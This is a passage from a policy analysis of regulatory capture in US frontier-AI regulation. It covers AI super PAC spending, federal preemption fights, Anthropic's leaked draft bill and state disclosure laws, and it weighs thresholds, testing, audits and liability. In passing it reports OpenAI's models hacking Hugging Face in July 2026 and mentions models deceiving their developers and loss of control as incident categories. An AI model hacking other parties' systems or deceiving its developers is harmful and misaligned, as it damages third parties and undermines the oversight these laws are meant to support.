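Lobbying records show how much attention the industry pays to Washington. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 percent of them. But American lobbyists have to disclose which bills and subjects they discussed, not which side their client took. Election spending is more informative because the groups that do it usually announce what they want.

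In December 2023 a16z said it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. Experts in only four of Wei and colleagues' interviews thought donations were an important channel of influence at the time. In August 2025 Leading the Future launched as a network mainly of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. Public First, a rival network, followed a few months later.

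| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic (millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

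Most of these figures come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The figures on Public First's donors come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Leading the Future's reported funding depends on whether its affiliates are counted. In its official filing for August to December 2025, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million and spending $11.0 million. NOTUS (2026) reported that the committee's own figure for the second half of that year was $125 million, which included affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Outsiders can't fully check the larger figure. According to Citation Needed, one affiliate, a nonprofit called Build American AI that campaigns against stricter rules, does not have to name its donors.

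The two networks fought their biggest battle over Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Using federal records, Sledge puts their combined spending on his Democratic primary at $21.3 million, slightly below Stan's figure. That was 42 percent of their total primary spending. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

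After that, the industry mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Their advertisements varied with the audience. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A group that pays for both, mostly in safe seats, probably wants goodwill from future members of Congress and has little interest in changing voters' minds about AI.

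White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

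Leading the Future easily meets Carpenter and Moss's test of intent, since it announced its aims. The evidence that it got results is much weaker, because the elections produced no national rulebook and left the RAISE Act in place. The spending could still have worked as a threat. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules as one purpose of the super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision would leave no record.

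The donor lists fit poorly with the accelerationist claim that AI companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI's president, Brockman, became one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which campaigns for light rules. He gave his own money and may disagree with the company's policy, but such a disagreement would be remarkable. Anthropic fits the claim better. A network it helped to fund supported Bores, who had written a safety law, and spent nearly twice as much on his race as Leading the Future did. However, that law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so supporting Bores would have done little to protect Anthropic from startups.

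### Who wanted to override the states?

Leading the Future's main demand, federal preemption of state AI laws, had already failed once. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* attributes the defeat to arguments by worker and consumer advocates that the moratorium would take away tools states were already using. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to propose a federal framework to replace state laws.

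Trump officials and much of the industry supported preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that companies wanted to avoid a complicated patchwork of rules and officials wanted to help innovation. Grassroots activists on the left and right wanted far-reaching state laws, and Chip Roy, a very conservative Republican congressman, called preemption a "non-starter".

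Anthropic took a middle position in June 2026, when it asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it first passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

That month, two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, made a more serious offer. Their draft bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and a safety report before releasing a new frontier model. A safety group said this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier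 AI safety yet proposed, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written.

Bullock's verdict matches what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation. In weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful but still worth having. The term "strong capture" would fit only if Bullock is right about the harms and companies were responsible for the preemption clause. Companies certainly wanted one, but so did the White House, and a bill needed votes from Republicans who had their own reasons to dislike state regulation.

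The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues more generally that a weak federal standard works like a moratorium, because it stops states from passing strict laws and puts little in their place. Such a standard would be an example of corrosive capture, much like the federal override of state mortgage laws.

Accelerationists would answer that preemption helps small companies, which can't track fifty sets of rules. This is their best argument for preemption, and it's strongest for state laws on ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, which can apply to a company of any size. The argument is weak for laws on frontier models, because SB 53's main duties and the RAISE Act already exempt smaller companies. If Congress overrode them, the relief would go almost entirely to the largest labs.

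### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was milder than Anthropic's public statements had led people to expect. Because Anthropic never meant to publish it, the bill is unusually good evidence of what the company will settle for.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill relied on outside evaluators to assess frontier models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill* (2026), the evaluators would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

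Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on social media. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and answers it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed most about three parts of the draft.

Cimino said that Anthropic wanted federal law to preempt state law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The draft let states protect children and whistleblowers and keep their common law on liability. He promised to make clearer that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. But he defended common federal standards for publishing test results and reporting incidents, which are much of what SB 53 requires, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the year before.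 Mowshowitz thought the proposed federal standard was nowhere near strong enough to justify preempting state law.

Cimino compared the procedure for blocking a model to the way officials deal with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He argued that a court should be able to act quickly, but that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also noted that the lab would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the lab.

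Mowshowitz read this as Anthropic putting its business interests first. Another possible reason is that the government had restricted two of Anthropic's models in June without any such procedure, and a company with that experience might want a judge involved whether or not it cared about profit. Mowshowitz also thought the June episode was badly handled and wanted a formal process, though one that favoured speed.

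The third dispute was about how much harm a model would have to threaten before the law applied. Cimino said Anthropic had copied the threshold from California law and it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz thought such thresholds had always been a compromise, and that events like the attack on Hugging Face had strengthened the case for lowering them.

If Congress had passed the draft and it had harmed the public, that would have been corrosive capture. The draft had no obvious barrier to entry. Developers would not have needed a licence, and the high burden of proof for blocking a model would have protected newcomers as much as it protected Anthropic. The draft might have helped Anthropic by requiring rivals to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had already promised to do, but those rivals would mostly have been other large labs. Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear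 to obtain strict regulation, but the leaked draft suggests that the company was privately asking for less than many safety advocates wanted.

Whether the draft would have harmed the public depends on the alternative. It would have added federal duties where none existed, which is better than Congress doing nothing but worse than the stronger bill already before Congress, or state laws that keep getting stricter. Cimino said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a law that didn't also limit state or federal regulation, so a draft without preemption might have struggled to win their support. Mowshowitz understood the need to compromise, but objected that Anthropic had opened with the compromise.

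Carpenter and Moss's standard requires a change in policy, and the draft had not produced one because Congress had not passed it. Like Olney's letter, the draft is evidence of what a company hoped for.

### Do the campaigners and the labs share funders?

Some accelerationists think that in AI the same people supply both the money and the moral argument, whereas Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were separate groups. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and both are among the biggest donors to AI safety research and advocacy.

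Readers of a safety group's work are entitled to know about this overlap. But Tallinn and Moskovitz had been funding AI safety work for years before Anthropic existed, which suggests that their worries led to the investment and not the other way round. Their shares don't give them a simple reason to want strict rules either, because a rule that kept out Anthropic's competitors would raise the shares' value, while one that slowed Anthropic down would probably lower it.

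Anthropic's investors also disagree with one another. NOTUS lists one of them, Joe Lonsdale, among the main donors to Leading the Future. Because Anthropic's investors have given money both to strengthen AI regulation and to weaken it, their donations probably reflect their own opinions rather than the company's plans. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, these donations would be relevant to a charge of capture by Anthropic only if the company helped direct them.

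David Sacks has also disputed the independence of METR, which evaluates frontier models, including Anthropic's. METR says it takes no payment from the labs for its evaluations, though it accepts free access to their models and computing credits. This answers the simplest version of the charge, but METR could still have a subtler bias because it relies on donations from people who take AI risk seriously and needs the labs' cooperation to do its work. A list of donors can't show whether such a bias exists, but one could test for it by checking whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than it treats OpenAI or Google.

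Anthropic's own gift to the nonprofit associated with Public First is a much closer match to Yandle's theory, because a company that the law would regulate is paying people to campaign for it. Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for that purpose. Amodei's personal $1 million went to the super PAC network itself.

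Anthropic's money has not bought the loyalty of the wider safety movement, however. When Politico published the draft bill, safety advocates were among its loudest critics, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it within days. The Baptists in Yandle's story, by contrast, never noticed what the bootleggers were getting out of the law.

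## Which kinds of safety rule are most open to capture?

The kind of capture to worry about depends on the kind of rule. Licensing gives an established lab its best chance of keeping competitors out, because an official can refuse or delay a newcomer's application. A duty to publish safety plans does almost nothing to keep competitors out, but companies can easily make it ineffective because they write the plans themselves.

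Neel Guha and colleagues compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). They argue that all four require a regulator to decide what counts as a trustworthy model, but experts have not agreed on how to measure that. The large labs know the most about the models, so they could end up shaping the regulator's decision.

One response is to start with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and make the rules more specific as regulators gain expertise, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality. One of the paper's stated assumptions is that frontier developers can handle uncertainty about what the law requires. Google can, but a company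 trying to become a frontier developer may not be able to.

| Design | Who pays, and does the cost grow with the firm? | Officials' discretion | Who writes the standards | How firms could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Applicants; delay hurts newcomers most | High | An agency, probably with the labs' help | Get easy terms for existing licence holders |
| Testing before release | Labs or taxpayers; similar cost for each model | High if officials can block a release | An agency or approved testers | Demand a high burden of proof |
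| Disclosure above a size threshold | Large labs; mostly a fixed cost | Low | Each lab, for itself | Promise little and redact a lot |
| Third-party audits | Large labs; partly a fixed cost | Low | Legislators and auditors | Choose a friendly auditor |
| Liability | Whoever causes harm; grows with the harm | Very low | Courts | Lobby for caps and exemptions |
| Industry self-regulator | Members, through fees | Low, unless the government supervises closely | The members | Outvote everyone else |
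| Private certifiers | Labs that opt in | Moderate: officials approve the certifiers | Competing certifiers | Move to the most lenient certifier |

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states with frontier AI laws all chose disclosure above a size threshold. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three laws are similar enough to work as a national standard, because labs will offer their best models in all three states. For frontier models, this is another reason to discount the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

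Each law uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on other companies' models are neither.

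A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

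The laws differ mostly in how they check up on companies:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who pays for enforcement | The state | Large developers | Large developers |
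| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The New York and Illinois entries come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the final Illinois law delays the audits until 2028.

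No large developer may develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the law lists no grounds for rejecting a statement and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. An accelerationist has more reason to watch the clause that lets the regulator consider additional reporting requirements, because California gave no official that power.

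### Does SB 53 exempt smaller companies?

Amodei told Sacks that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This is true of the law's main duties but not of all of them. In the text held by AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, four duties apply to every frontier developer, even one with no revenue at all:

- It must publish a short report with each new frontier model.
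- It must report serious safety incidents to the state.
- It must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- It must not punish safety staff who report a danger, or stop them from doing so.

The short report has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and output types, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Someone could write that in an afternoon. The state can fine only large developers for neglecting these duties. The protection for employees is more serious, since a worker can sue a developer of any size for retaliation, and the court can make the company pay the worker's legal fees.

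So the exemption isn't complete, but the remaining requirements would hardly stop anyone from competing. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to recall a model or shut it down, and its security provisions cover only unreleased weights. Open-weight developers can therefore comply with it, but they might not be able to comply with a law that included recall powers.

Compliance costs are harder to estimate. The most specific figure is still the AEI writer's estimate of at most $562,000 for the first year of New York's law, which came from language models. An official estimate would be much better, especially for the Illinois audits. A flat maximum fine is lightest, relative to size, for the companies the law is mainly about. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold, but would have been only about 0.014 percent for Anthropic in late 2025. SB 1047's fines would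 instead have risen with a lab's spending on computing.

Evidence about the effect on smaller developers is thin. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) writes that startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them higher compliance costs, but gives no figures. The startups could be right if customers or investors start to demand the same documents from everyone. California's first official summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027, and the other two laws have not taken effect. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the year since SB 53 passed, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will influence AI governance well beyond the state.

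### How the bills got weaker

SB 53's legislative history is some of the best evidence of industry influence on an AI law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (July 2025) described a bill that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. The committee added the audits to follow advice from the expert group that Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. To spare startups, it also added a revenue threshold of $100 million to a bill that had previously used only a computation threshold.

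By September the bill no longer required audits. The committee's second analysis, also called *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". The maximum fine had dropped from $10 million to $1 million, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and risk assessments of internal use had become confidential. Opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Three other business associations opposed the bill unless amended, while Anthropic supported it.

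One change looks worse after the events of 2026. The July draft required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, and any loss of control that damaged property. The final law requires a report only if the theft or loss of control causes death or injury. No one has reported injuries from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, so under the final law a developer would have to report an incident like that only if it met another test, for example because a model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe.

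New York's bill changed in similar ways. Its first version would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An early New York State Senate text applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The final amendment used California's revenue threshold instead and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

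California comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for corrosive capture than most cases in the AI debate. Policy changed, an official document connects the change to the bill's opponents, and the expert group's advice gives a fairly specific account of the public interest, which the law moved away from. But legislators had just seen a stronger bill vetoed and may have given up the audits to get something signed. If so, this would be what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the law is still worth having.

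The same amendments made SB 53 less useful as a barrier to entry, since they raised the revenue threshold fivefold. Lobbying that weakens a law can help small and large companies at once, so it doesn't always set incumbents against newcomers.

### Thresholds in the wrong place

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) shares Andreessen Horowitz's worry that the frontier moves so fast that computing thresholds will eventually cover companies too small to comply.

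The opposite problem has appeared first. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification to LessWrong readers that this figure includes the training that follows pretraining. The state laws count that training too. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

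The laws require reports on particular models. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the compute threshold, it is a large frontier developer and must publish a framework. But it has no legal duty to publish a transparency report on a Claude model trained with less compute, however capable that model is. A lab that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, even if it earned $50 billion a year.

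Better algorithms weaken a law that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a quarter of what it was the year before. A model that took 4 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 could be matched with 10^26 in 2026 and a quarter of that in 2027. The law would stop applying to models with a dangerous ability just as more companies became able to build them.

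The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold, which is what accelerationists fear. Their fear has some basis in SB 53, whose opening section states that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". So far, though, California's revenue threshold has only gone up, and New York and Illinois adopted the higher figure. A legislature could also lower the computing threshold and leave the revenue threshold unchanged. This would cover the missing Claude models while giving startups no new duties beyond the short report and the other basic requirements.

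A revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a lab that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could train the most powerful model in the world without the state requiring a safety framework from it. Adding a second test, such as yearly spending on research and computing, would cover that lab and still exempt nearly every startup.

Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier rather than individual models, because companies update their models almost weekly and it may become hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. Another idea is to measure ability more directly. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Labs also rarely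 publish it, so a regulator would have to trust their figures or check them inside the labs.

Somebody must also have the power to change the threshold. California's July draft would have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, but extending it to poorly funded ones would have required a new law, which was a sensible protection for newcomers. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting in January 2027. A single company would have more trouble winning over legislators than one official, but legislators act more slowly, and this threshold needed changing within a year.

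### Testing and the "DMV for AI"

Disclosure lets the public see what a lab has done but doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He wanted the government to be able to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk, and compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

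Amodei proposed that officials could block a model only because of those four dangers, and that the law must protect companies from political favouritism. He left open whether the government would do the testing itself or authorise and inspect private organisations to do it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

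Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Constantin reported that Sacks would rather rely on product liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks suggested that fears of AI harming people were "becoming a panic".

The worry about queues is reasonable, and Amodei's own essay supports it. He writes that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through regulation, and that AI will soon produce so many new ones that it will "jam or overload" the system. He doesn't explain why an AI regulator wouldn't be overloaded too. He also admits in a footnote that Anthropic has found it hard to write good safety rules for itself. He thinks a rigid list could easily lead to 95 percent of the effort going to requirements that matter very little.

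The length of the queue depends mostly on what counts as a new model. If ten labs each release four models a year, the testers have 40 to examine. If each lab releases an update every week and every update needs a test, they have 520. A rule that required tests only for new models and for updates that added dangerous abilities would keep the number manageable. But someone would have to decide which updates added such abilities, and a lab would have a strong incentive to call its next model an update to avoid a test.

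Deadlines can shorten the wait for approval but reduce safety. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug companies fees, and the agency agreed to review their drugs within set times. Reviews became much faster, but in 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. The agency disputed some of the data. A deadline for AI reviews would protect new companies from endless delay, but it would also put pressure on testers to approve models they hadn't finished examining.

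Nothing like Amodei's plan exists at the federal level. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with labs. It can also examine open-weight models without permission, and has done so with DeepSeek's. Amodei called an executive order Trump signed in 2026 a step towards a greater role for government, but Axios reported that he wanted it to make testing mandatory. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of the current testing system.

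Officials have discretion even without a testing law, and they used it against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. A law that said which tests a model must pass, who runs them and how a company can object might give officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

A testing rule can also become weaker before anyone adopts it. In June Amodei wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private testers, but the Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October did not require testers to have a licence.

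### Who pays the auditor?

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks on the labs. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as the first in any state AI law. The auditor must have technical expertise, and neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. The lab can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

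These are good rules, but the lab still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also mainly checks whether the lab obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework. If that framework commits the lab to very little, even an honest auditor will give a careless lab a good report.

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors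 were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether an AI model might deceive its developer. Still, Illinois could easily adopt part of the method. It already charges large developers for the cost of running the law, so it could collect the audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

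A shortage of auditors would do less damage in Illinois than under the June 2024 version of SB 1047, which required a certificate before release. An Illinois lab that can't find an auditor risks a fine but can keep releasing models. It also has 90 days after first qualifying as a large developer before the audit requirement begins.

### Liability and private regulators

Liability rules give officials the least to hand out. Companies don't need permission to compete, and they pay only if they cause harm. This is why Sacks can favour liability and still oppose an approval system. Constantin notes that the European Union's strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove the company was careless.

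Liability works badly for the largest disasters, though. A company worth $100 million can't pay for $10 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to worry about the other $9.9 billion. This favours small, reckless companies over large ones, whereas accelerationists accuse safety rules of favouring large companies. Large companies can also lobby for limits on what they owe. America's nuclear industry got one in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped what plant owners would have to pay after an accident.

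Ball would offer labs some protection from liability in exchange for meeting higher standards. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies, which would certify labs that chose to join. A certified lab could not be sued under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, when a customer misused its model. Several certifiers would compete, so no single body would decide what safety means, and a newcomer that one certifier treated unfairly could try another.

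That is a real advantage over a single licensing agency, but the certifiers would be competing for only five frontier labs. A certifier that lost one might lose a large part of its income, and the easiest way to keep a lab is to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they depend on the government noticing when a certifier has become too lenient, which takes much of the expertise that Ball doubts a central regulator would have. Joining is voluntary, but a newcomer that stayed out would face lawsuits from which its larger rivals were protected.

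Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry self-regulator modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, who fund it through fees. Its staff understand the business, and it can change its rules faster than Congress can pass a law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its punishments.

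FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and reserves board seats for small ones. A similar self-regulator for frontier AI might begin with five or ten members, all direct competitors, who would set the requirements for new members. The Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board because practising dentists controlled it and the state did not actively supervise them. An AI self-regulator would have the same fault unless a strong public body supervised it, and the labs could use it to make agreements on matters other than safety.

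Some accelerationists like the idea of self-regulation anyway. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found startup founders and investors enthusiastic about the White House's approach. They have little to fear if self-policing means that each company oversees its own products. If it means a body with power over its members, the risk to startups depends on how many votes OpenAI and Google would get.

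### Safeguards

Regulators who employ their own technical staff depend less on what the labs tell them. This helps against both kinds of capture, because the staff can recognise a useless requirement as well as a weak one. But their expertise isn't enough if managers can overrule them, as happened at the Federal Aviation Administration before the 737 MAX report. A regulator could make overruling experts harder by publishing their advice whenever managers reject it, with anything dangerous redacted. SB 53 protects safety staff at the labs who report a danger, and staff at the regulator need similar protection.

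The risk of capture also depends on how the regulator is funded. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the full cost of enforcement. Because the payment is compulsory, a lab can't threaten to withhold it from a strict regulator, as it could from a private certifier. The regulator also doesn't have to ask legislators for money every year, when the labs could lobby for a smaller budget. Neither text specifies whether each developer's "pro rata" share depends on its size. If they all pay the same, the cost will fall hardest on a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue, and a charge based on revenue would be fairer.

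Frazier recommends sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, along with money to collect data on whether the law works. This is appealing for AI because the 10^26 threshold became outdated so quickly. But the record of such clauses is discouraging. Many American states adopted sunset reviews for their licensing boards from the 1970s, but Thornton and Timmons, in *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), found only eight cases in forty years of a state ending the licensing of an occupation. The people who benefited from a licence turned up to defend it. A sunset clause also gives companies that dislike a law a chance to end it just by blocking its renewal. It may be better to set expiry dates for the thresholds but not for the basic duties.

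Rights of appeal protect newcomers most directly, provided that appeals are quick and cheap. If a startup has to wait two years to win in court, the victory probably comes too late to help. A large lab can use a slow appeal to keep selling a dangerous model. A law could deal with both problems by letting the government halt a model at once, as Mowshowitz wanted, and requiring it to defend the decision before a judge within days. When the regulator refuses or delays permission, the company should get a hearing just as fast. If competitors and members of the public could also challenge approvals, the regulator would have a reason to avoid favouritism in both approvals and refusals.

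## If capture is a real danger, does that defeat the case for safety rules?

Fast appeals, expert staff and better thresholds make capture less likely, but no design can rule it out. Someone could support all these safeguards and still think a rule the labs might bend is worse than no rule. That judgment is the last step of the accelerationist argument, from "the labs will shape the rules" to "people should oppose the rules".

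### A profitable rule can still be right

In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits on these gases, which scientists believed were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes, so it may have expected to profit. Governments agreed on limits the next year, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Even if DuPont supported the limits for profit, the environmental case for them was sound.

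Andreessen accepts this in principle, but some later critics argue almost entirely from motive. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic cannot afford for AI to lose its "effective oligopoly" unless the company's revenue keeps accelerating. That may be true, but it is only evidence of what sort of rule Anthropic would like, not of what any actual rule would do.

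Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business originated the rules. When a company writes a rule, that is a good reason to be suspicious of it, but it doesn't show which way the rule is biased. For example, Anthropic wrote the draft bill that leaked in October 2026, and safety advocates mainly complained that it was too weak.

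A speaker's motive becomes evidence when people have to take the speaker's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you see a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. An expert with nothing to gain would warn you 90 percent of the time if it was dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't, so a warning should raise your estimate to about 69 percent. A lab that benefits from sounding alarmed might warn you 90 percent of the time if it was dangerous and 60 percent if it wasn't, so its warning should raise your estimate only to about 27 percent. The lab's motive makes its warning weak evidence but has no effect on how dangerous the model is.

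Labs can benefit from sounding alarmed even if no law results. Newcomer describes the argument that Anthropic's dire warnings are the best possible marketing, because every company wants a model powerful enough to be frightening. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* quotes Sam Altman as saying that announcing you have built a bomb is "clearly incredible marketing", though he was talking about a competitor.

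Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern. That is evidence against the charge of cynicism, but it doesn't show that their claims are reliable, since an honest person can find it easier to believe things that are good for business.

Some evidence doesn't depend on a lab's word. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company that could report the attack itself. OpenAI's response was also expensive. Kahn reports that it paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. A company that only wanted publicity could have issued a press release without pausing training. LeCun's suspicion is more reasonable about the AI cyberattack that Anthropic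 announced in 2025, because the public knew about it mainly from Anthropic.

People who distrust the labs' accounts of the risk have a reason to want somebody else to check them. A law that makes labs let in outside testers is a safety rule, so distrust of the labs supports at least one kind of regulation.

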